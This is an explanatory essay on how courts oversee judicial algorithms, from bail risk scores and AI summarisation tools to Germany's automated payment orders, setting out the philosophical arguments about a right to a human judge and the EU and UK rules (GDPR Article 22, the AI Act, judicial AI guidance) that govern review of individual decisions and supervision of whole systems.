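# Human oversight of judicial algorithms: reviewing each decision or supervising the whole system

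## What do judicial algorithms do, and at which points can people supervise them?

A judicial algorithm is software that informs, drafts or makes court decisions. Examples include a points system that turns a criminal record into a risk score, a language model that summarizes a long case file, and a program that issues orders against debtors. Some of this software is much older than the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). The local court in Stuttgart, for example, has issued payment orders by computer since 1982.

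People can oversee judicial algorithms in two broad ways. In individual review, a person examines a single case and can change its outcome. In system-level supervision, which some writers call collective or institutional oversight, people control an algorithm's design, testing, approval and effects across all cases. The scope for each depends on what the software does.

### Risk scores, text tools and routine orders

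Courts use risk scores when a decision about someone's liberty depends partly on predicting whether a defendant will return for trial if released, or whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) informs bail decisions. Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah use it statewide, according to *Implementing the PSA*, a guide from APPR, the initiative that helps American courts adopt the tool.

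The PSA adds up points for nine factors, as APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains. The factors cover the person's age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, any charge already pending, earlier convictions of various kinds, missed court dates and earlier sentences to incarceration. The points for each factor depend on the outcome being forecast. Four factors count towards the risk of missing court, seven towards the risk of a new arrest and five towards the risk of a new arrest for violence. The totals for missing court and for a new arrest are converted to scores from 1 to 6, while the total for violence is converted to a flag that is either present or absent.

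*Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, found that most risk tools now in use rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. One of these tools is the LSI-R, which is widely used in sentencing and probation. The only exception the review identified in use was a machine-learning model at Pennsylvania's parole board.

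In New Jersey, staff combine a defendant's Public Safety Assessment (PSA) scores with the current charges to produce a recommendation. The prosecution and the defence both see it and can argue against it, and a judge decides whether to release or detain the defendant. New Jersey Courts counted 54,633 assessments in 2024.

Text tools are newer, and many are still being tested. They summarise files, search case law, transcribe hearings or help to write orders. In June 2026 the British government announced AI assistants for the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes in England and Wales (Computer Weekly, *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week*, 2026). The pilot is to cover the analysis of case material, legal research and the search for cases that are ready for trial (Scottish Legal News, *England*). *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (IANS, 2026)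 reports that India is testing a research assistant for judges and has developed a second tool, Digital Courts 2.1, that helps them dictate orders and judgments. Dictation software types reasoning that the judge supplies, but a language model can also propose the reasoning, which the judge then edits.

Checking a summary is harder than checking a score. Anyone with the criminal record and the points table can recompute a PSA score. But a summary may leave out the one page that mattered, and the judge can find that out only by opening the file the summary was meant to replace. Courts have begun to write rules on AI for their own judges. In *Summarize This?*, Salyzyn (2026) noted that the Canadian Judicial Council had just updated its AI guidelines and that several Quebec courts had issued their own a month earlier. Scottish Legal News reported that the judiciary of England and Wales published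 a position statement in October 2026 that allows AI to support court work but not to replace judicial decisions.

Germany's payment-order procedure, the *Mahnverfahren*, goes further, because the software issues the order itself. It is for debts that nobody seriously disputes. Šijanski and Barber describe the steps in *The German order for payment procedure (Mahnverfahren)* (about 2006). A creditor fills in a form with the parties, the amount and, usually, a catalogue number for the type of claim (No. 4 is repayment of a loan). The creditor sends no evidence. The program checks the form, the court's jurisdiction and a few points of substance. For example, it refuses the order if the interest claimed exceeds the legal limit. If the creditor can fix a defect, the program generates a letter asking for a correction. Unusually large sums and serious inconsistencies go to a *Rechtspfleger*, a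 court officer with legal training who is not a judge. Otherwise the order goes out without anyone looking at the claim.

The debtor then has two weeks to object, on a form that comes with the order, and does not need to give reasons. If the debtor does not object, the creditor can apply for an enforcement order, which has the force of a default judgment. The debtor then has another two weeks to object, and an objection in that period sends the case to ordinary proceedings.

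All German states now automate the procedure, and the court does not examine whether the claim is justified before it issues the order, according to the European e-Justice Portal's *European payment order* (September 2025). North Rhine-Westphalia alone recorded 1,802,138 cases in 2025, according to the state justice ministry's table *Geschäftsentwicklung der Mahnsachen vor den Amtsgerichten* (2026). The Stuttgart court has handled about 30 million cases since 1982 and issued more than 20 million enforcement orders, on average 42 days after the application, according to Statistisches Landesamt Baden-Württemberg's *Modernisierung Online-Mahnverfahren* (2024).

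The PSA and the text tools are decision support, because a judge still makes the decision. The German payment order is an automated decision, meaning one that takes effect without a human having considered the case. It counts as a decision even though any debtor can stop it with a signature, because a bailiff can enforce it if the debtor doesn't respond, and no human has to read the claim at any stage. The distinction has little to do with how advanced the software is. Fixed rules from 1982 make automated decisions, while even a language model that can process a murder file is decision support as long as a judge decides the case.

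### One case, from design to appeal

Suppose police in New Jersey arrest a 22-year-old woman for burglary. People began to shape her case years earlier, when they chose what the PSA should predict and from which data. Utah Courts' *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* explains that earlier tools combined the risk of missing court and the risk of new crime into one number. The PSA's designers wanted separate scores. Separate scores matter to her because a person who forgets court dates may need only a text reminder, and a judge could not tell from a single number which risk was high.

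APPR reports that the data came from 1.5 million cases in nearly 300 jurisdictions, and that about half of those cases were usable. In the others, the records were incomplete or the court had kept the person in jail, so nobody could know how they would have behaved if released.

With rule-based software, the choice at this stage is how to interpret the law. Contini (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Transformation of Humans, Law and Technology Interactions*, argues that whoever writes a legal rule into code is the one who actually interprets it, because the system will enforce that reading every time and users cannot choose another. Someone filling in an online form can enter only what its fields accept, whereas a clerk can ask a colleague whether a rule really means that. Contini therefore asks what part lawyers and judges should have in writing the code, and who checks it against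 the statute.

The next stage is testing, which the PSA's developers did on New Jersey cases as well as national ones. This was sensible because a tool that predicts well nationally may predict badly in one state.

Then someone has to approve the tool for use. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* tells jurisdictions to assemble a policy team that includes community members, and to make sure they have the data and staff to run the tool. They must also write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that links scores to conditions of release. In the matrix, officials decide as a matter of policy whether a score of 4 means a monthly phone call or an ankle monitor, and they do so before the woman in the example has done anything.

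After the arrest, a judicial officer is the first human who can consider her case individually. The officer decides whether to issue a warrant that sends her to jail, with a preliminary PSA result among the criteria. If she goes to jail, a judge normally decides on release within 48 hours. The judge sees the scores, hears both sides and may override the algorithm, which means making a decision that departs from its output. Torres, Vaughn and Williams (2025) observed 330 cases in one New Jersey courtroom and found that overrides were common, though this does not show how often they improve on the tool. This process is an example of prior approval, in which a human must examine every case before the decision takes effect.

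If the judge detains her, her lawyer can appeal. This is review on request, in which an individual decision is reviewed after it is made and only if a party asks. For most German debtors, it is the only individual review available. An appeal can also affect the software, not just the single case. Contini notes that superior courts have already rejected the interpretation of the law built into particular court systems.

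Once her case is over, people can study its outcome alongside many others. Every year, New Jersey's judiciary compares defendants' PSA scores with what happened later. Of the defendants released in 2023 with the lowest score for new crime, 10.9 percent faced a new charge while awaiting trial, compared with 66.2 percent of those with the highest. A court could also draw an audit sample, a random set of decided cases that someone re-examines to estimate how often the system errs. If people find a fault, they can reopen the past decisions it affected, which means going back to correct them.

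The findings of such a study depend on what it examines. *Gerichtliches Mahnverfahren* (2024), by Bavaria's audit office (ORH), concluded that the state's automated payment-order court had too many staff and that data-centre costs per application had nearly tripled between 2004 and 2020. These findings don't show how many of the orders were for debts that nobody owed. Estonian judges came closer to that question. According to ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases*, the volume of payday-loan claims showed that lenders were neglecting their duty to lend responsibly, and the judges concluded that the expedited procedure did not suit consumer credit.

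### In, on and over the loop

Writers on automation often classify oversight by the human's position relative to a "loop", the cycle in which a system takes in a case and produces an output. The label with the most settled meaning is "in the loop". AlgoSoc's *Operationalising human oversight of AI-supported judicial decision-making*, the outline of a Dutch doctoral project, describes a professional who interprets, reviews and if necessary challenges the system's outputs. In the strictest form, a person must approve each output before it takes effect, as the New Jersey judge does.

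People use the other two labels more loosely. A human "on the loop" usually watches the system while it runs, lets ordinary outputs through and steps in when something looks wrong. The German *Rechtspfleger* roughly fits this description, because the officer remains in charge of the proceedings, can have any case printed out and receives the cases that the program cannot finish. The officer is in the loop for those unfinished cases.

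People "over the loop" choose the goal and the data, test the system, approve it, study its results, and can change it or switch it off. Some writers would label part of that work "on the loop" instead. Review on request fits none of the labels well, because a party to the case starts it and the supervisor may never hear of cases in which nobody complains. Naming the point at which a person can act is usually clearer than using a label.

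### What oversight is for

The AlgoSoc project begins by asking what human oversight in court is supposed to achieve, a question with at least four answers.

One purpose of oversight is to correct errors, such as a score calculated from somebody else's record or an order for a debt already paid. Another is to fit the decision to the person. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges can respond to facts that never enter the data, such as a defendant's remorse. A score may be correct by its own rules and still be a poor guide to what should happen to a particular defendant. Oversight may also keep a named official responsible for the outcome. And it may maintain public trust in the courts, which depends on both what happens in the process and what people believe about it.

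A form of oversight can serve one of these purposes and fail another. Judges with discretion can fit a decision to the defendant, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that fatigue and the defendant's demeanour can sway them too. The AlgoSoc outline warns that judges may use their discretion so differently that any gain in consistency disappears. Oversight can also make a judge responsible for an order without giving the judge a way to find mistakes in it. In Contini's account, the developers and owners of traditional court software answer for how it works, whereas with AI that responsibility moves to the judges who use it, even when they cannot see inside it.

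The German right to object works well for debtors who open the letter, but those who don't may face enforcement even if they owe nothing. New Jersey's yearly comparison could reveal a badly designed scale, but it would not help someone who is in a cell now. A judge's signature may reassure the public even if the judge has not read the file.

Some proposals would have a human decide or review every case, while others would have people supervise how the system is designed and what it does across thousands of cases.

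## Why should each person be able to have a human decide or review their case?

Margaret Satterthwaite is the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, an independent expert who reports to the General Assembly. In *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (2025), she says that a tribunal can be independent and impartial only if people have access to a human judge. She applies this to small claims too, because a person may depend heavily on a sum that seems minor to a court.

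The report asserts the right without much argument, but it includes reasons from judges. Some said that family cases need sensitivity and human understanding. Others said that only a human verdict can respect the dignity of a criminal defendant, or that AI cannot reason and so cannot give reasoned decisions. These arguments rest on different premises, and some call for much less human involvement than others.

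### Being heard

Satterthwaite quotes Pakistan's Supreme Court, which wrote in 2025 that justice is legitimate when people believe that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". On this view, being heard matters even when it doesn't change the result. For example, a tenant evicted after a judge has listened to her has received something that a tenant evicted by a computer has not, even if both owed the same rent.

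Legal philosophers disagree about why litigants should be able to contest a decision. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025) compare theories on this question in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*. On one theory, contesting a decision is useful because litigants catch mistakes. On others, allowing it is a form of respect, either for the litigant's ability to reason or for the litigant as someone who lives in relationships with other people.

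The weak point is that the Pakistani court wrote about what people believe. A litigant can wrongly believe that a bored judge was listening, and attitudes to machines can change. The legal commentator Lat, in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)*, mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. But The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* raises the possibility that the public will come to prefer decisions made by AI. If being heard matters because of what people believe, the argument could weaken within a generation. The argument doesn't depend on public opinion if being heard requires someone to actually listen, but an inattentive human would not meet that requirement.

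### Dignity

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial. Lefley, in *AI in the Courtroom*, argues that courts should interpret the article in light of human dignity, which includes protection from dehumanisation. Lefley warns, among other things, that judicial AI could decide a case without anyone hearing the litigant and without human judgment or empathy. *A Procedural Right to a Human Judge* (2026) argues that Article 6 and the equivalent article of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already require a human judge by implication, and that lawmakers should now make the requirement explicit.

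In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020), a law professor at the University of Chicago, is sceptical of the argument that human decisions protect dignity. He points out that "dignity" has no fixed meaning (a 2011 survey found the justices of the US Supreme Court using it in five senses). He also doubts that people keep more dignity before a human than before a machine. In a crowded welfare office or criminal court, an official may rank a person within minutes, discuss their failings in public and take a dislike to them. Huq thinks an impersonal machine might be less humiliating.

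That is a guess about how people feel, and Huq presents it as one. It weakens the idea of dignity as a feeling more than it weakens Lefley's version, in which the wrong lies in how the state treats someone. But Lefley still has to explain why automated treatment is dehumanising in itself. That is easier to accept for a murder verdict than for a computer-printed order to pay an undisputed phone bill.

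### Facts that no rule foresaw

People who want humans involved often assume that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve it.

The 22-year-old whom New Jersey police arrested for burglary might once have missed a court date because she was giving birth. The Public Safety Assessment adds points for missed court dates, whatever the reason. Its designers could make an exception for childbirth, but other defendants might have missed court because of a flood or because a relative hid the letter. Nobody can list every such reason in advance, but a judge can ask her why she missed court.

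Geddes (2022), in *The Death of the Legal Subject*, contrasts predictive algorithms, whose authority rests on patterns across a population, with a legal tradition of careful attention to the individual. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that in a society that is already structurally unjust, algorithms alone lack a nuanced enough model of which cases are relevantly similar.

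Binns himself raises a serious objection: institutions may apply human judgment unevenly. If some defendants get a judge's full attention and others are judged by the score alone, individual justice is itself unfairly distributed. Huq objects that humans generalise too. A judge who believes the story about childbirth is relying on experience of how far other people's excuses could be trusted. The argument for human review therefore has to be that humans can notice when a generalisation doesn't fit.

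The argument is also strongest against tools with a fixed set of inputs. A language model can process an excuse that no designer listed, so Binns's claim about such models has to rest on what judgment is rather than on a missing input field.

### A judge who could be the defendant

Many defences of human judges rely on machines making mistakes that humans would catch. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) expect that defence to weaken as machines improve, and they look for one that would apply even if a machine outperformed every judge.

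Their answer is "role-reversibility". They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be liable to have the same kinds of decision made about them. Their main example is the criminal jury. A juror who convicts a neighbour this year could be the defendant next year, and knowing this should affect how the juror judges. Role-reversibility also makes the verdict a form of self-government, because citizens are judging one another. They suggest, half-seriously, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants, but a machine cannot go to prison, so it can never be in the defendant's position.

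*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that role-reversibility, meaning that judges could themselves be judged under the law they apply, is only a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve in a different way. For example, one might want human judges to be subject to the law because people who are above it tend to become careless or cruel. A machine might need some other safeguard. Human judges may also fall short of role-reversibility in practice. A well-paid judge could in theory default on a payday loan, but few judges can seriously imagine it.

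Henderson and Brennan-Marquez have since added to their case. In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), they argue that role-reversibility makes mercy possible, that a humane legal system needs mercy, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Tasioulas, in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, defends mercy's place in court but notes that Kant thought mercy to offenders was almost always a grave injustice, and that Bentham and Hegel broadly shared his scepticism. Huq adds that mercy is discretionary, so nobody can have a right to it. Even so, a prisoner who has no right to a pardon can still have a right to ask someone who is able to grant one.

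### Someone who answers for the reasons

Article 6 also requires judges to give reasons for their judgments. The argument from accountability is that somebody must have acted on those reasons and be able to defend them. If software reaches a result and then produces a justification, it is unclear whose reasons they are. Metikoš and van Domselaar explain that some methods for explaining AI outputs produce only a plausible account, which may not match how the system reached its result. A litigant may therefore rebut the explanation without addressing anything that affected the outcome.

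The opposing view is that only the result matters. Tasioulas describes a test proposed by the law professor Eugene Volokh, who would accept an AI judge if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as those of human judges. It would not matter whether the software "really" followed the law in reaching its decisions, as long as they conformed to the law. Huq makes a different point, that officials often give no reasons. The US Supreme Court refuses most appeals without explanation, and trial judges rule on objections with a single word. He adds that an algorithm has reasons behind it, because its designers chose its purpose and data.

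The designers can give real reasons why missed court dates count towards a risk score, but those reasons are general and don't explain why this woman should be in jail tonight, which is what she wants to know. Still, if the complaint is that missed court dates should not count at all, the designers are the right people to answer it, not the judge who read the score.

### Huq's case against the right

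Huq considers whether any of these ideas, or others, could support a general right to a human decision. He limits himself to machine learning and to government decisions that give people benefits or coerce them.

He first asks what the right would mean. Humans design, train and maintain every such system, so on a loose definition every decision already involves a human. The right means something only if it guarantees a human who acts after the machine has classified a particular person. His test case is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She got help only because one conscientious person looked into the result.

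The first possible basis for a right to human decision or review is accuracy. Huq replies that people have never had a legal right to a correct decision, only to a process that keeps errors acceptably low across all cases. He also reads the evidence as showing that machines often make fewer errors than people at tasks both can do. One study he cites estimated that, among defendants accused of domestic violence, replacing judges' decisions with an algorithm's could cut the share of those released who reoffended from 20 to 10 percent.

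He isn't persuaded by the argument for participation for its own sake either. He notes that in American criminal trials, where the right to take part seems strongest, most defendants exercise it through a lawyer, and those who represent themselves have to follow rules they barely understand. He argues that the court may be as opaque to an untrained defendant as an algorithm would be.

Huq gives more weight to the idea that people should be able to supply facts the machine lacked, as Taylor could. But he thinks a right to human review could make a system worse overall, depending largely on who uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program refuses 1,000 applications and is wrong about 50 of them. Half of those 50 people appeal, and reviewers correct 80 percent of their cases, which removes 20 errors. But 200 people whom the program rightly refused also appeal, and reviewers wrongly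 side with 15 percent of them, which adds 30 errors and brings the total to 60. Huq expects who appeals to depend more on wealth, education and class than on the merits of a case.

Huq offers some evidence that human discretion can do harm. He treats the US federal sentencing guidelines as a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made them advisory in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply, nearly doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found wider racial gaps. He concedes that a disparity does not by itself prove a mistake. He also objects that review is pointless where the law allows only a fixed list of facts to count, and that correcting cases one at a time may delay fixing the system that produced the errors.

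He also rejects two other grounds. One is that people may defer too much to machines, which he thinks audits could deal with. The other is that automation may give the state more power over individuals, but he doubts that scattered individuals with a right to appeal could do much about it.

Huq suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he leaves the details to later work. On this approach, Taylor's case would depend on whether the system that classified her was flawed, which an error in her own case does not settle. In his Psyche essay *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq applied the idea to appeals and argued that effective review has to look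 at a tool's overall performance and capacity for improvement.

### What Huq's critics can say

Huq also limits his argument, because he thinks machines are currently unsuited to decisions with an ethical or normative element, and he says many questions in civil and criminal trials have one. He disagrees with Satterthwaite mainly about high-volume decisions and about predictions, such as those made at bail hearings.

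Solove and Matsumi (2024) would draw that limit more widely. They argue that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms aren't ready to handle and may never be. They also argue that relying on quantifiable data changes what is being decided. In bail decisions, for example, a tool can estimate the chance that someone will miss court, but how much risk justifies jailing someone who hasn't been convicted is a moral question. Solove and Matsumi agree with Huq, though, that humans often review algorithmic output badly.

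Taylor's case also shows a gap in Huq's alternative. A program can be well calibrated and still be wrong about her if it has been given another woman's record. To use the right Huq proposes, she would need evidence she is unlikely to have about how the program performs on thousands of other people. It would be much easier for her to show an official her identity card. Huq is right that the law tolerates some wrongful convictions, but it also lets convicted people appeal so that known errors can be corrected.

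His arithmetic depends on how review works. Reviewers should make few new mistakes if appeals are easy to decide and rest on documents, but his worry is reasonable if the outcome depends on how sympathetic the applicant seems.

### In every case, or only on request?

Where role-reversibility applies, it requires a human to make every decision. It concerns who holds the power to decide, and a right of appeal doesn't change who made the first decision. Binns's principle, read strictly, also covers everyone, because each person's case has its own merits whether or not they complain.

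Being heard, by contrast, requires only review on request, because a person who turns down a fair offer of a hearing has no complaint. But for the offer to be real, people must learn of the decision, understand it and be able to object without much trouble. Review on request can also provide accountability if a judge then decides the case afresh and gives reasons. Whether it protects dignity depends on the harm. It would meet the worry that nobody hears the litigant, but it comes too late for someone already jailed because of a decision that no human considered.

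These arguments assume that the human does the job properly. Suppose a judge instead spends 30 seconds on each file and approves whatever the software proposes. That judge hasn't heard anyone and won't notice an unusual fact, so the arguments about being heard and noticing unusual facts don't support this kind of review. Role-reversibility still formally applies, since the judge could be a defendant one day, but that won't influence a judge who never thinks about the defendant. The judge's name is still on the order, so an appeal court can overrule them and the public can criticise them. This accountability has some value, but the judge is answering for reasons that aren't their own.

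Satterthwaite warns that having a human in the loop will often not be enough to ensure that the judge decides independently, because people tend to defer to a machine's suggestions. Thorough checking would also use up the time that the software was supposed to save. She therefore recommends system-level supervision alongside the right to a human judge. She wants judges to decide which tools courts adopt, the tools to be tested in pilots first, and key information about them to be made public.

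### A 200-euro debt and a prison sentence

For a 200-euro debt claim, most of these arguments support review on request. The questions are usually narrow, such as whether the debtor borrowed the money and has paid it back, and the debtor is the person most likely to know. Satterthwaite says that small claimants should not have to give up human adjudication. Germany's payment-order procedure doesn't formally make debtors give it up, since they can object without giving reasons. Huq's worry about undeserving appeals has little force here, because an objection only means that the creditor may have to prove the debt.

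Brennan-Marquez and Henderson defend human judgment only in "certain spheres", with the criminal jury at the centre, so their argument does not necessarily require a human for every such order. A clerk who signed hundreds of orders a day without reading them would also add very little.

Review on request fails debtors who never open the letter. It also fails those who open it but don't know they have a defence, for instance that the lender should never have made the loan. The Estonian judges who objected to expedited orders for payday loans were worried about lenders' duties of that sort. Debtors can't raise a point they have never heard of, so somebody else has to look for it, either in each file or across all the lender's claims.

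For a prison sentence, however, every argument for a human applies before the decision takes effect, and the judge has to give the case real attention. Even Huq's reasoning supports this. He would not leave the moral judgment in sentencing to a machine, and he sees a special problem with using statistics to establish what someone did. In an example he adapts from the philosopher Martin Smith, a laptop shows a blue screen 90% of the time, so its owner, who is out, can reasonably bet that it is blue now. A friend who walks past and sees blue has better evidence for some purposes, because she would have seen something else if the screen had been another colour. Statistics about people who resemble the defendant are like the owner's evidence. They would be the same whether or not this defendant committed the crime, so punishing people on that basis would not deter anyone from committing one.

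The two sides disagree most about predictions of the future. In *Beyond Algorithmic Equality*, Dancy (2026) notes that factors such as money troubles, parental neglect and having suffered domestic violence can raise a risk score in sentencing or parole. Dancy argues that such tools may treat people as predestined to commit crime. Satterthwaite would never allow predictive analytics to be a basis for detention. Huq has no general objection to statistical evidence in bail and parole decisions, provided the tool is good.

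## What does the law now require for each case and for the system?

The EU already gives people a version of the right to a human decision that Satterthwaite supports and Huq rejects. A person can invoke this right in her own case, such as a loan decision or a court order. Other rules apply to the whole system, such as a duty to test a tool before any court uses it. If a supplier skips the test, a regulator can act against the supplier, but that doesn't change any court judgment. Several countries now have both kinds of rules for their courts. The distinction matters because some rules that seem to promise individual review only regulate how companies design the software.

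### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based "solely on automated processing" and have a legal or similarly serious effect on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. The GDPR covers civil courts, and a separate EU directive has a similar rule for police and criminal courts.

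A court that automates decisions would normally rely on the exception for decisions authorised by law, the loosest of the three exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the exceptions for contracts and consent, the article guarantees at least human intervention, a chance to put one's point of view and a way to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, it requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, which the legislature chooses. The GDPR's preamble lists human intervention among the safeguards in every case, but a preamble guides interpretation and is not binding, unlike an article.

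Germany's automated payment order seems to fit this exception. German procedural law expressly permits machine processing of the applications. The debtor's right to object is a stronger safeguard than a right to request human intervention, because an objection prevents enforcement, while a request only leads an official to look at the order again.

The word "solely" creates a loophole, since an organisation can put a person at the end of the process. *When is a decision automated?* notes that governments often defend their algorithms by saying the tool does not make the final decision, as the British government did with a visa algorithm. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, rejected a commercial version of that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA case.

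A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this conclusion rested on a finding of fact by the German court, which was that a poor score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases. The Court also worried about a gap in protection. People subject to automated decisions are entitled to meaningful information about the logic involved. If only the bank had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have owed OQ that information, and the bank could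 not have supplied it because it didn't have it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the Court's concern that companies could circumvent Article 22 if scoring were only "a preparatory act". The Court also read the article as a prohibition in principle, which means that people don't have to invoke it to be protected, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

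It is unclear how far this reasoning extends to courts. Suppose a family court uses software to recommend how much maintenance a parent should pay, and its judges adopt the figure in 97 percent of cases. The Court's concern about circumvention applies here too, because a judge's signature should not take a case outside Article 22 if the software has settled the amount. A lack of information about how the software works is less of a worry, since a court can insist on buying a tool it can explain.

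The 97 percent is also ambiguous. The judges may be deferring to the software, or it may apply a formula so settled that they would have reached the same figure on their own. Finding out would require comparing what judges decide with and without the tool. So whether one parent has a right under Article 22 could depend on whether judges deferred to the software in thousands of other people's cases, which the parent cannot easily find out. Where judges often depart from a score, as Torres and colleagues found in one New Jersey courtroom, a similar argument would probably fail.

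The EU's July 2026 reform of its AI rules, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amends the AI Act and the regulations on aviation and machinery but not the GDPR, so Article 22 is unchanged. The reform is part of a wider package that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. A separate proposal in that package would reword Article 22 as a list of conditions under which automated decisions are lawful. It would keep the exception for decisions authorised by law, so it would probably change little for courts.

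Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since replaced Article 22 in its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act generally permits such decisions with safeguards and keeps tighter limits for those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates systems. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" uses. Annex III lists many of these, including tools meant to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts.

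Recital 61, in the Act's preamble, allows such tools to support judges but not to replace them, and adds that the final decision "must remain a human-driven activity". No article of the Act repeats this, so a litigant who suspects that software decided her case would do better to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which, unlike a recital, is legally binding.

Article 14 of the AI Act, "Human oversight", mainly requires whoever builds the system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They should also be able to disregard or reverse an output, or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary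 competence, training, authority and support.

Neither article requires anyone to examine a particular case. A tool could comply with Article 14 if judges were able to override every output, even if they never did.

The other main duties also concern the system. Suppliers must manage risks, use suitable data, test the tool against measures and thresholds they set in advance, and then track how it performs in use. Article 27 requires a public body to assess the likely effect on fundamental rights before it first uses a high-risk tool. The assessment covers how often the body will use the tool, whom the tool is likely to affect, what harm could follow, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if something goes wrong. The court must then monitor the tool and report serious incidents. Suppliers of court tools normally certify their own compliance, and the Act sets no maximum error rate.

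Under the Act, a court must tell individual litigants when it uses a listed tool to help make decisions about them. Anyone the decision harms can ask for a clear explanation of the tool's role. The Act doesn't entitle that person to a new decision, which would still require an ordinary appeal.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed tool if it poses no significant risk of harm. A tool may qualify because it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, or only prepares for a human assessment. The exemption does not cover tools that profile people, so a tool that scores individual defendants remains high-risk.

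Programs that summarise the case file are harder to classify. A supplier could argue that they only prepare the judge's work, but an omission in the summary may decide the case without the judge knowing. The supplier initially decides whether its own product qualifies. It must document its assessment, which national authorities can ask to see, and register the tool in an EU database. The law firm Cooley notes that the Commission wanted to abolish this registration, but the EU's lawmakers kept it in a simpler form. Recital 61 also leaves out purely administrative tools, such as software that anonymises judgments.

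Some automated procedures may fall outside the Act. Its preamble excludes software that only executes rules written entirely by humans, which seems to describe Germany's payment-order program. If so, the Act regulates a language model that suggests a paragraph to a judge but not this program, which issues millions of enforceable orders.

The high-risk duties don't yet apply to courts' tools. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that would assess compliance were not ready. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the new date for Annex III tools is 2 December 2027, and national authorities, not the EU's AI Office, will supervise AI used in the administration of justice.

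Cooley also gives a deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities. In the original Act, that date applied to systems already in use when the high-risk rules took effect. If it still does, a court that installs a tool in mid-2027 and leaves its design unchanged could use it for three years before having to comply.

### What judges and legislatures have written for their own courts

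In the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, the judges of England and Wales set a duty that applies to every AI output. The central rule, quoted by Rose (2026) in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*, is that the responsible judge must have "reviewed, verified and approved" whatever AI contributes to the work, and stays fully accountable. Scottish Legal News adds that AI may not displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or exercise of discretion.

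The statement also sets rules for the system as a whole. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. A steering group assesses legal, ethical and security questions before a new product or use can go ahead. Pilots have examined how much human checking the tools need, but the rule doesn't specify an amount. "Verified" could mean that the judge reads the whole file behind a summary or checks a few page references.

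The statement complements the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which also covers clerks, judicial assistants and other support staff. Sir Colin Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, said the guidance reinforces judges' personal responsibility for everything produced in their name, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). The New York State Unified Court System (2025) adopted a policy for its judges and staff in the same month. Its chief administrative judge said AI is not designed to replace human judgment.

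The Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022 created a power to let adults plead guilty to very minor offences online and be convicted and given a fixed fine automatically, without a magistrate considering the case. It covers only offences that cannot lead to prison and that ministers have specified in regulations. Ministers suggested starting with travelling without a train or tram ticket and fishing without a licence. Defendants must opt in, and a magistrates' court can set aside an unjust conviction. The power appears never to have been used. If ministers activate it, English law will allow convictions in cases no human has considered, even though it requires a judge to verify a chronology written by AI.

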